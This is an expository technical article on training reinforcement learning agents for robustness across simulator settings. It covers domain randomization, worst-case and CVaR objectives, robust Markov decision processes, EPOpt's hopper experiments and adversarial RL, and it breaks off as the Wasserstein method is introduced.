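# Training reinforcement learning agents on worst-case simulator settings, and the need for a simulator that can be changed

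## Simulators, adjustable parameters and worst-case objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a walking robot, the positions and velocities of its joints), takes an action (a torque at each motor) and receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, meaning one attempt at the task from start to finish. Many researchers discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to maximize its expected return.

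The expected return depends on both the policy and the environment. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a transition model and a discount factor. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, and "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains Markov decision processes from the beginning.

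### From one simulator to a family of environments

Trial and error on a physical robot is slow because the common algorithms need very large numbers of attempts. It can also be dangerous, because a half-trained policy can behave erratically enough to damage the robot or its surroundings. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) gives both reasons for training in simulation instead. Each simulated attempt takes few resources, and many copies of a simulator can run in parallel.

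Neural networks are good at exploiting any regularity in their training environment, including regularities that the real task lacks, so an agent trained in a simulator can perform worse when transferred to the real task. This loss of performance is known as the sim-to-real gap. Even an ordinary change can cause this gap. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a factory that replaces a robotic arm with another whose specifications differ slightly, which changes the transition model but not the task.

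Most physics simulators have settings that imitate such changes. Let $p$ be the list of simulator parameters, the numbers that set how the simulated environment behaves. For a simulated one-legged hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues name torso mass, ground friction and joint damping. Each value of $p$ gives a different Markov decision process $M(p)$ with the same states and actions, so a simulator with adjustable parameters defines a family of environments. The trainer hopes that some environment in the family resembles the real task but does not know which. In the basic version of the problem, the policy receives the state but not $p$, and a single policy has to work in every environment in the family.

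### Average, worst case and the range between

Let $J(\pi,p)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in $M(p)$. A policy has one expected return for each $p$, and the trainer has to decide how to combine them into a single score.

Domain randomization takes the average. The trainer picks a probability distribution $D$ over the parameters and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim D}\,[J(\pi,p)].$$

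In practice, domain randomization means drawing new simulator parameters at the start of each training episode and otherwise training as usual. According to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026), practitioners typically vary masses and geometries, and for camera-based tasks they also vary textures, lighting and field of view. The method is easy to implement and makes good use of parallel hardware, which helps explain why it is widely used on robots.

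The worst-case, or max-min, objective drops the distribution and keeps only a set $U$ of parameter values, the uncertainty set:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{p\in U} \; J(\pi,p).$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It is the average return over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim D}\,[\,J(\pi,p) \mid J(\pi,p)\le y_\varepsilon\,],$$

where $y_\varepsilon$ is the level that the policy's return falls to or below with probability $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$ this is the plain average, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. Rajeswaran and colleagues, whose EPOpt algorithm trains on the worst tenth of sampled simulators, call it a softer version of max-min.

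An example shows how much the objectives can differ. Suppose a legged robot must cross a floor of unknown friction, and the trainer compares two policies at three equally likely friction values.

| | High friction | Medium friction | Low friction | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Policy B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 60 |

Policy A scores higher than B under domain randomization, 70 to 65, but lower under the worst-case objective, 20 to 60. CVaR over the worst third of cases includes only the slippery floor, so it gives the same scores as the worst-case objective. Over the worst two thirds, A averages 55 and B averages 62.5. The policies tie at 64 when $\varepsilon=5/6$, and B scores higher for any smaller $\varepsilon$, so even a mild aversion to bad cases is enough to choose B here.

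The objectives also require different knowledge. The average requires the right probabilities. If the slippery floor had a probability of more than about 41 per cent, and the other two shared the rest equally, B would also have the better average. The worst case requires no probabilities, but it depends entirely on what the trainer includes in the set. Without the slippery floor, A would be better on every objective.

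The usual complaint about max-min is that it is too pessimistic. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) objects that max-min treats the environment as an adversary of the agent, and averages over transition models instead. Nguyen-Le and Matni make a similar point about robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst case. They note that it tends to be over-conservative but comes with guarantees that domain randomization largely lacks. Max-min gives a guarantee of this kind, since B's 60 is a lower bound on its expected return on any of the three surfaces. A's 70 is an average that doesn't match its return on any one surface, so it doesn't describe how a robot that always works on the same slippery floor will perform. Whether the guarantee justifies giving up five points of average return depends on whether a score of 20 in the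 application means a slow crossing or a broken robot.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The theory behind the worst-case objective predates deep reinforcement learning. It came from operations research, where analysts estimated transition probabilities from historical data and worried about the errors. Its usual starting points are Iyengar (2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). In a robust Markov decision process, the transition model may be any member of an uncertainty set, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over that set. In the original work, the set was a statistical confidence region around an estimate, but it can also consist of the models $M(p)$ that a simulator generates.

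In the ordinary problem, the Bellman equation breaks a long task into single steps. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the best expected return obtainable from it, and it equals the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The robust version inserts a minimum:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}\,[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,].$$

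Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. The equation evaluates each action under the least favourable distribution in its set, then selects the action with the best resulting value. To solve it, one starts from any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side at every state, uses the results as the new guess and repeats. Each sweep shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the guesses converge to a unique solution.

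This works well on small problems. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report behind the 2005 paper, tested it on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the decision-maker chooses at each step whether to stop and collect or continue. With sets drawn at 95 per cent confidence, the robust policies earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary policies on the estimated model, but their worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. On random discounted problems, robust value iteration took a little under twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000. Iyengar called these results preliminary.

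The equation requires rectangularity, which means that the worst transition model can be chosen independently for every state and action. Without it, the separate minima may not form a single model in the set. A weaker form, s-rectangularity, requires independence between states but allows links between the actions within one state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) proved that, in full generality, no other kind of uncertainty set is compatible with this step-by-step method.

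Simulator parameters generally violate both forms of rectangularity. For example, one friction coefficient affects the transitions in every state where a foot touches the ground, so fixing the transitions in one such state fixes them in the others. The 2026 paper *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* lists shared parameters as one natural source of non-rectangular sets, for which a Bellman-type equation typically fails.

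Iyengar's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion, with between 10 and 50 blue. Someone draws a ball, says first whether it is green, and reveals the exact colour later. A bet on red has a 30 in 90, or 1/3, chance of winning whatever the mixture. A rectangular analysis may use one mixture for the first announcement and another for the second. The lowest chance of "not green" is 40/90, with 10 blue balls, and the lowest chance of red given "not green" is 30/80, with 50 blue balls. Multiplying them gives 1/6, which is half the true chance and impossible with any single mixture. Applying the robust Bellman equation to a simulator's friction range has the same effect, because it may use a different friction value at each step. The result is still a valid lower bound on the return, but it guards against combinations of friction values that no single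 floor could have.

Without rectangularity, computing the worst-case return of even one given policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, which means that no efficient method is known and most researchers expect none. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating it is also NP-hard. The calculation is still manageable for a simulator with few settings. With three friction values, for example, a trainer can run the policy on each and take the lowest score. It becomes harder with many parameters, since a grid of ten values for each of six parameters already has a million points. It also becomes harder when the trainer wants to find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one.

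### Fixed for the episode or chosen anew at each step

Authors often describe the minimum as the move of an imaginary adversary who sets the parameters to hurt the agent. In their conference paper *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish a stationary model, in which the adversary picks the transitions once, from a time-varying model, in which it may pick again at every step. They judged the stationary game hard to solve. The time-varying game can be solved with a Bellman recursion, but because its adversary has more freedom, the return it guarantees is never higher than in the stationary game.

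The worst-case return can be much lower when the adversary may change the friction at each step than when it must fix it for the whole episode. For example, a robot might have to climb a ramp, which earns 10 only if friction is high, and then slide a crate across the floor, which earns 10 only if friction is low. With friction fixed for the whole episode, the robot earns 10 at either setting. If the adversary can choose again at each step, it makes the ramp slippery and the floor rough, and the robot earns nothing.

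Iyengar proved that the two adversaries do equal damage to a stationary policy, one whose choice depends only on the current state, when the uncertainty set is rectangular. This result does not cover the robot with the crate, because the same friction value applies to both steps. The equality also fails for policies with memory. In an example from Grand-Clément's 2026 notes, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one that leads to a reward of 1 and one that leads to nothing. The agent does not know which action is rewarded, but it is always the same one. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best memoryless policy tosses a coin every time and guarantees an expected return of about 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin once, observes the outcome and then always takes the rewarded action guarantees about 4.29. If the adversary could swap the actions at every visit, the first observation would not help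 later choices and the guarantee would fall to 2.37.

Which adversary is realistic depends on how fast the uncertain quantity changes relative to the agent's decisions. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, where conditions may well have changed before a driver returns to the same junction, with data networks, which operate so fast that the uncertain delays may barely change between visits. The mass of a robot's torso is closer to the second case. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) observe that the main deep-learning methods for robust training nevertheless let the parameters change freely from step to step, so a pendulum's mass and rod length may be quite different an instant later. They attribute over-cautious policies to this freedom and propose limiting the change per step, $\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le L$. Setting $L$ to zero gives the fixed adversary, a very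 large $L$ gives the free one, and a small positive $L$ suits slow changes such as wear in the rod.

### Four kinds of access to the environment

These choices decide what the trainer has to be able to do with the simulator.

*Setting parameters at the start of an episode* is enough for domain randomization and EPOpt. The trainer chooses $p$, runs the policy to the end of the episode without interrupting the simulation, and records the return. This access corresponds to an adversary that fixes $p$ for the whole episode.

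*Changing parameters during an episode* lets an adversary act while the agent does. Zouitine and colleagues need this because, in their training loop, a second learned policy changes the parameters slightly at every step. The simulator has to accept a new mass or friction mid-episode and continue from the same state.

*Branching from a state* means computing the next state from the same state and action under several parameter settings. It is the most direct way to evaluate the inner minimum of the robust Bellman equation, because that minimum compares the possible outcomes of one decision. Mankowitz and colleagues use this method. Their agent acts only in the nominal (unperturbed) environment, but each learning update takes the lowest value among the next states produced by three differently perturbed simulators. This is the most demanding of the four, because the trainer must be able to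 place a simulator in an arbitrary state as well as set its parameters. A simulator that allows this also meets the requirements of the two weaker kinds of access. A physical robot does not allow it, because once the robot has moved, nobody can repeat the same moment with a heavier torso.

Without a simulator that can be altered, a trainer can only collect data in one fixed environment. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* that average-case and worst-case parametric methods both assume a simulated version of the real environment and the ability to modify its parameters. Their method instead collects data in the nominal environment and then calculates unfavourable next states. These data don't show the effect of lower friction, so the trainer has to assume how far, and in what sense, real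 transitions may differ from the recorded ones. The uncertainty set therefore describes distances between next states, whereas in the parametric methods it describes masses and friction coefficients.

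## EPOpt: training on the worst tenth of sampled simulators

To train a policy, EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization) requires only that the simulator's parameters can be set at the start of an episode. Rajeswaran and colleagues designed it as a wrapper around an ordinary learning algorithm. The wrapper selects the simulated episodes that the algorithm learns from and changes nothing else.

The main EPOpt experiments used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method, as the ordinary algorithm. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy for a batch of episodes, then adjust the neural network to make actions from high-return episodes more probable and actions from low-return episodes less probable. TRPO also limits how much each update can change the policy.

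### One iteration, line by line

Before training, the trainer chooses a probability distribution over the simulator parameters to represent their beliefs about the real task. Each iteration then has five steps.

1. Draw $N=240$ parameter settings $p_1,\dots,p_{240}$ from the distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode of up to 1,000 steps in each simulator $M(p_k)$. Record the trajectory $\tau_k$, the sequence of states, actions and rewards.
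3. Compute the return $R(\tau_k)$ of every trajectory and find $Q_\varepsilon$, the $\varepsilon$ percentile of the 240 returns.
4. Keep the trajectories with $R(\tau_k)\le Q_\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ these are the worst 24 of the 240.
5. Give those trajectories to TRPO for one policy update and discard the rest.

With EPOpt, nobody has to specify in advance which settings are hard. If the policy falls over on slippery floors, episodes with slippery floors fill the worst tenth until the policy learns to cope with them, and then another setting takes their place. However, 216 of the 240 simulated episodes are used only to locate the percentile. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) put the loss of sample efficiency at a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, which is tenfold here, and recover part of it by sampling difficult conditions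 more often.

### Why the update needs a baseline

A policy-gradient update weights each trajectory by its return minus a baseline $b$. The update makes the trajectory's actions more probable if the weight is positive and less probable if it is negative. When the update uses the whole batch, any constant $b$ gives the same gradient on average, and a well-chosen $b$ only reduces noise.

This is no longer true once the update uses only the worst trajectories. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient of the conditional value at risk (CVaR) and found that it requires one particular baseline, the percentile itself:

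$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\,[\,(R(\tau)-Q_\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)\;\mid\;R(\tau)\le Q_\varepsilon\,].$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the policy network, and $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under that policy. The percentile appears because changing the policy also changes which trajectories belong to the worst fraction. Without it, the estimate stays wrong no matter how many episodes the trainer samples, and Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the error is arbitrarily large.

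Suppose the selected trajectories returned 400, 900 and 1,300, and the percentile is 1,300. Without a baseline, each trajectory's weight is its return. All three weights are positive, so the update makes these trajectories more probable, even though they are among the worst in the batch. Subtracting the percentile as a baseline changes the weights to −900, −400 and 0, so the update reduces the probability of the worst trajectory most.

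EPOpt's own baseline falls in between. It is a linear function that estimates the return still to come at each moment of an episode. Rajeswaran and colleagues fit it only to the selected trajectories, so it lies near their average, about 867 in the example, and the weights are roughly −467, 33 and 433. These weights don't give the gradient in the formula, so the convergence proof of Tamar and colleagues doesn't carry over to EPOpt. An experiment still supports using the baseline in practice. After 100 ordinary iterations, Rajeswaran and colleagues switched to $\varepsilon=0.1$ with and without the baseline, and without it the hopper's performance collapsed within a few updates.

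### Why training starts with every trajectory

EPOpt trains on all the sampled simulators before restricting training to the worst tenth. In the experiments that compare values of $\varepsilon$, the first 100 iterations use $\varepsilon=1$, which is plain domain randomization, and the last 100 use the smaller value. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable when they used the smaller value from the start. An untrained policy fails in almost every episode, and selecting the worst episodes discards the few in which it does something useful.

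Greenberg and colleagues later named this problem "blindness to success" and gave a proof of it. They illustrate it with a maze that has a short route and a long one. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses one. In a fifth of episodes, a guard on the short route takes an average of 32 points. The long route has the best CVaR, but a learner trained only on its worst episodes may never discover this. With the standard method, as many as 90 per cent of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, so they ended with the same low return. Every selected return then equals the percentile, so every weight $R(\tau)-Q_\varepsilon$ is zero and the policy stops changing.

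If a quarter of all episodes share the lowest return and the learner trains on the worst twentieth of each batch of 400, the theorem implies that its probability of escaping the trap within a million updates is below one in ten million. Greenberg and colleagues address this difficulty by lowering $\varepsilon$ gradually from 1 to the desired value. EPOpt addresses it more crudely, by making the change in a single jump.

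### Hard settings and unlucky episodes

EPOpt's algorithm does not match its stated objective. The objective ranks parameter settings by $J(\pi,p)$, the expected return in each, but step 3 ranks single trajectories. The rankings differ whenever returns vary within one setting, and they do vary here because the starting state is random and the policy adds noise to its actions to explore.

Suppose that 216 of the 240 settings are easy. In these, the policy earns 3,000 nine times out of ten and stumbles the tenth time, earning 500, so its expected return is 2,750. In the other 24 settings it always earns 2,000. The worst tenth by expected return is those 24 hard settings. If one trajectory from each setting is ranked instead, the worst tenth contains about 22 stumbles from easy settings and only about two trajectories from hard ones. Most of the update then trains the policy to avoid stumbles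 that have nothing to do with mass or friction.

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, point out that the literature uses "worst case" for both bad luck within one model and bad parameter values. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, proved how the CVaR of single-episode returns combines the two. It equals the expected return against an adversary who may multiply the probability of any combination of setting and chance events by at most $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the limit is a factor of ten, so the adversary can make some hard settings ten times as likely, or make them twice as likely and a run of bad luck within them five times as likely.

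Rigter and colleagues want protection against both. Their example is an automated taxi, whose passengers dislike a very long journey whether heavy traffic or a series of red lights caused it. Someone concerned specifically with the sim-to-real gap has more reason to separate the two. Averaging ten episodes per setting would largely do this, but each iteration would then need 2,400 episodes instead of 240. The distinction seems to matter little for the finished hopper policy, because in a given simulator the 10th percentile of its returns over random starting states was nearly the same as its expected return. Earlier in training, when falls are common and exploration noise is larger, luck probably affects the selection more.

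### The hopper and half-cheetah experiments

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt on two simulated robots that move in a vertical plane. The hopper has one leg, three motors and a 12-number state. The half-cheetah has two legs, six motors and an 18-number state. Both earn reward for forward speed plus a bonus of 1 for every step they stay upright, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode ends when the robot falls, so a robot that falls early misses most of the possible return.

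They varied four parameters of each robot. Each parameter followed a bell curve cut off at a lower and an upper limit.

| Parameter | Hopper: range | Half-cheetah: range | Hopper: mean (standard deviation) | Half-cheetah: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 3–9 | 3–9 | 6 (1.5) | 6 (1.5) |
| Ground friction | 1.5–2.5 | 0.3–0.7 | 2 (0.25) | 0.5 (0.1) |
| Joint damping | 1–4 | 0.5–2.5 | 2.5 (1) | 1.5 (0.5) |
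| Armature (joint inertia) | 0.5–1.5 | 0.05–0.2 | 1 (0.25) | 0.125 (0.04) |

A preliminary test varied only the hopper's torso mass. Under ordinary TRPO policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9, the hopper became unstable at even slightly different masses and fell when trying to move forward. Under an EPOpt policy, it hopped well at every mass tested, and almost as well as under each TRPO policy at that policy's training mass.

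The main test varied all four parameters. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained each policy for 200 iterations, or 48,000 simulated episodes, then measured its return on a grid of parameter values. In the table, "Mean parameters only" means ordinary TRPO trained in one simulator with every parameter set to its average.

| Hopper policy | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
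|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean parameters only | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

Most of the gain in average return comes from varying the simulator, since plain randomization nearly doubles the mean. Selecting the worst tenth then lowers the mean return by 161 points, about 5 per cent, but more than doubles the 10th percentile, from 1,354 to 2,848.

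The 10th percentile jumps because the hopper falls less often. A return of about 2,500 corresponds roughly to a hopper that stays on its foot for the whole episode. With $\varepsilon=1$, the policy falls short of 2,500 in more than a quarter of the tests, compared with between 5 and 10 per cent with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The hopper therefore falls at the 10th percentile with $\varepsilon=1$ but stays up with $\varepsilon=0.1$. At the 5th percentile it falls in both cases, so the return there rises by only 420 points. Weaker selection, with $\varepsilon=0.5$, gave a slightly lower 10th percentile than no selection.

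A grid gives extreme settings as much weight as ordinary ones, but the training distribution seldom produces extreme settings (a torso mass of 9 is two standard deviations from the mean). The percentiles therefore come from a harsher mix of simulators than the policies trained on. For the half-cheetah, Rajeswaran and colleagues published maps of return over mass and friction instead of a table, and the $\varepsilon=0.1$ policy did well across the whole map.

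### Why the worst twentieth gave no further gain

The 10th percentile is 215 points lower at $\varepsilon=0.05$ than at $\varepsilon=0.1$, even though the policy trains on a harsher set of simulator settings. This is partly because the objective at $\varepsilon=0.05$ rewards improvement only in the worst twentieth of settings. The 5th percentile, at the edge of that region, rises slightly from 1,618 to 1,662, but all higher percentiles fall. The median drops by 347 points, so the hopper appears to move more slowly across the settings in exchange for a small gain in the worst ones.

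The gradient estimate also gets worse. Each update uses 12 trajectories instead of 24, so over the last 100 iterations the policy learns from 1,200 trajectories instead of 2,400. Tamar and colleagues warn that the estimator has high variance for small $\varepsilon$ because it averages over only $\varepsilon N$ samples. A run with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 480 settings per iteration would restore the 24 trajectories and show how much of the decline is due to noise. The differences are also small enough to need repeated training runs, since the standard deviations Rajeswaran and colleagues report with these figures measure the spread over test settings, not over training runs.

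### How EPOpt fared in other hands

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on six simulated tasks, with five runs of each experiment. They combined EPOpt with two common policy-learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). They measured how often the agent reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres, both on settings like those in training and on settings outside the training range.

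With PPO and a simple feed-forward network, EPOpt raised average success from 71 to 85 per cent on familiar settings and from 48 to 59 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The gains were largest on a pendulum that the agent must hold upright, where success on familiar settings rose from 32 to 77 per cent, and on the hopper, where it rose from 40 to 81 per cent. However, these EPOpt results varied widely across runs, with standard deviations of 39 points on the pendulum and 29 on the hopper. On three tasks with discrete actions, such as pushing a cart left or right to balance a pole, EPOpt produced no clear gain and some loss. With A2C, EPOpt failed almost completely, averaging 8 per cent success on familiar settings, compared with 77 per cent for plain A2C. Plain A2C, which trained on varied settings without EPOpt, also had the highest average success on unfamiliar settings, at 64 per cent.

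Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms generalize better than the specialized ones, but their EPOpt agents had little worst-case training. Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes in batches of 100, and EPOpt spent the first 10,000 at $\varepsilon=1$. That left 50 updates on ten trajectories each, or 500 episodes' worth of worst-case training, compared with 2,400 in the original experiment. The result is fair for algorithms given the same number of episodes, but it is weaker evidence about what selection can do when many more episodes can be run. The limited worst-case training doesn't explain EPOpt's failure with A2C, which was already apparent on the unmodified tasks.

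Hiraoka and colleagues retested the EPOpt rule with 36 random seeds on a hopper, a half-cheetah and a two-legged walker, using policies composed of several learned sub-behaviours. Their alternative maximizes the average return while requiring the CVaR to reach a set level. They set that level to the best CVaR any competing method had reached, and their policies met it while also scoring higher on average than EPOpt's. This suggests that ignoring good episodes lowers EPOpt's average return more than robustness requires. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a direct successor to EPOpt, Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization, that also optimizes both the average and the worst case.

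### Parameters that nobody listed

EPOpt can only vary what the trainer thought of varying. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, considered this a fundamental weakness. A walking robot trained on carpet may have to cross ice, and its mass or any number of other things may change. They argued that it is infeasible to list every parameter that could differ between simulation and reality.

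Rajeswaran and colleagues had already run a test relevant to the objection. They fixed the hopper's torso mass at 6 in every training simulator, varied only friction, damping and armature (joint inertia), and then tested the policy at other masses. It worked across a broad range of masses, far better than a policy trained on a single simulator, though less well than when mass was also varied in training. So robustness to the varied parameters can extend to one that was held fixed. But armature and damping affect how strongly the leg responds to a given torque, as torso mass does, so changing the mass was a fairly easy test.

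Queeney and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2023 with domain randomization on tasks with safety constraints. When they randomized a different parameter from the one that changed at test time, the agent did hardly better than one trained without randomization. This doesn't directly refute the hopper test, because they averaged over settings instead of selecting the worst. Together, the two experiments indicate that the benefit depends on how closely the effects of the varied parameters match those of the parameter left out of training.

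Pinto and colleagues' own solution, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), replaces the list of parameters with forces. They assume that a simulator error acts on the robot like an extra force. For example, a torso that is one kilogram too heavy behaves like the original torso with about ten newtons of additional weight and some extra resistance to acceleration. Higher friction acts like an extra force at the point of contact, opposing the motion.

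In RARL, a second neural network, the adversary, observes the same state as the agent and applies forces at points the trainer chose. On the hopper it pushes the foot, and on the half-cheetah it pushes the torso and both feet. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The agent learns for some iterations against a frozen adversary, then the adversary learns against a frozen agent, and the two phases repeat. If the adversary never changed, the agent could memorize its pushes.

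The adversaries learned something like the missing parameters. While the hopper was in the air, its adversary pushed horizontally against the motion. When the foot touched the ground, it pushed against gravity, which reduces friction. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task at the standard mass and friction, then tested them at other values. The RARL policies kept their returns over a much wider range of values than ordinary TRPO policies. Even without disturbance, their mean return was higher on four of the five tasks, although the best hopper policy came from ordinary training, with a return of 3,614 against 3,590 for the best RARL policy.

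These experiments compare RARL with ordinary training in one simulator, not with EPOpt, so they don't show whether applying forces works better than varying the parameters. Using forces also brings back the difficulty of choosing limits. In EPOpt, the trainer must choose a range for the torso's mass, such as 3 to 9, which an engineer can judge. In RARL, the maximum force takes the place of $\varepsilon$. A stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile, and one that is too strong makes the task impossible. Rigter and colleagues object that nobody knows how much force gives a desired level of robustness. The adversary can also choose a new force at every step, so it can produce sequences of motion that no fixed mass or friction would cause. RARL also requires a simulator that accepts outside forces during an episode, though its physical parameters can stay fixed.

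Randomizing every parameter that varies in the test does not guarantee a robust policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), a follow-up to RARL in which the agent trains against several adversaries at once, describes a half-cheetah trained on exactly the masses and frictions used in the later test. With a badly chosen parametrization, domain randomization still did worse than adversarial training. The policy had exploited part of the range and was brittle in the rest. With a better parametrization, domain randomization was the most robust method. Average performance can hide a sharp dip in part of the range. EPOpt's selection of the worst settings is meant to expose such dips, but the experiment did not include EPOpt. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that training ranges broad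 enough to include the test settings did not consistently beat narrower ones. On a task in which a robotic finger spins an object, a narrow range that excluded the test settings did well. Broader ranges make learning harder, which may hurt the policy more than the added coverage helps it.

### Correcting the distribution with data from the target

A trainer may also list the right parameters but centre the distribution on the wrong values. To address this, EPOpt's second component has the trainer run the trained robust policy for one episode in the target environment, use the recording to revise the distribution, and train again on simulators drawn from it.

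The revision follows Bayes' rule. The trainer draws candidate settings $p_1,\dots,p_M$ from some sampling distribution and gives each one the weight

$$w_i\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\text{prior}}(p_i)}{P_{\text{sample}}(p_i)}\;\prod_{t}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,p_i).$$

The product measures how well simulator $M(p_i)$ predicts each recorded step. The fraction corrects for drawing candidates from a distribution other than the current belief. EPOpt then fits a new bell curve to the weighted candidates and uses it as the belief for the next round.

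A single step can provide a fair amount of information. Suppose a simulator with torso mass 6 predicts a speed of 1.0 after a push-off, one with mass 8 predicts 0.8, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A recorded speed of 0.85 then shifts the odds towards mass 8 by a factor of about 2.7. Ten such steps shift them by a factor of about 22,000, and one episode can have a thousand steps.

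This calculation requires more from the simulator than policy training does. To find the probability of a recorded step under $p_i$, the trainer has to set the simulator to the recorded state $s_t$ (branching from a state), apply the recorded action and compare the outcome with the recorded one, then repeat this for every candidate. The target only has to supply ordinary episodes.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the procedure on a hopper whose mass and friction were very unlikely under the initial distribution. After 5 episodes in the target, the policy's return exceeded 2,500. After 11 episodes, the policy was good and the distribution had narrowed around the true values. TRPO, starting from random network weights and learning only in the target, needed more than 20,000 episodes to reach the same level.

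The comparison counts only target episodes. EPOpt also used 240 simulated episodes per iteration, which pass 20,000 after 84 iterations. That trade is worthwhile if the target is a fragile robot and simulation takes little compute. Rajeswaran and colleagues add that sampling candidates requires a lot of compute as the number of parameters grows, and that the update is unreliable when the initial distribution gives the true values almost no probability, unless the trainer draws candidates from a broader distribution.

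The worst tenth may not be the right target once data have narrowed the distribution. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that for linear systems, where the mathematics is tractable, averaging over the remaining uncertainty with a suitable sampling distribution reaches the best possible rate of improvement as data accumulate. The best known bound for worst-case control is looser, and the paper conjectures that worst-case control does improve more slowly because it is cautious by design. If something similar holds for neural-network policies, a small $\varepsilon$ is most useful early, while the trainer knows little about the target.

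The target in the adaptation experiment was the same hopper in the same physics simulator, with its mass and friction hidden from the learner, so some setting of the parameters reproduced it exactly. A physical robot has flexible joints, delays and worn parts that no value of mass and friction reproduces, but the Bayesian update will still concentrate on whichever setting best predicts the recorded steps. When the update multiplies the likelihoods of thousands of steps, it can put nearly all the probability on a wrong setting, and the next round of training then omits the variation that had made the policy robust.

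## Wasserstein robust reinforcement learning: searching for the worst parameters by gradient

EPOpt finds hard simulator settings by random sampling, which seldom hits the most damaging combination when a simulator has many parameters. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Abdullah and colleagues, 2019) replaces the sampling with a directed search. The method, WR2L, starts from a reference simulator, estimates how the policy's return changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the return. The policy then trains in the resulting simulator.

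A search for the worst parameters needs bounds, because otherwise it could raise the robot's mass until no policy could move the robot. EPOpt sets a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. WR2L instead limits how far the simulated motion may depart from the motion in the reference simulator, as measured by the Wasserstein distance.

### Measuring the distance between two simulators

The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, if each is pictured as a pile of sand with a total mass of 1. Work here means mass times the distance it moves. For example, if one pile has all its sand at position 0 and the other has half at 0 and half at 2, then half the mass has to move two units, and the work is 1.

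WR2L uses a version with squared distances:

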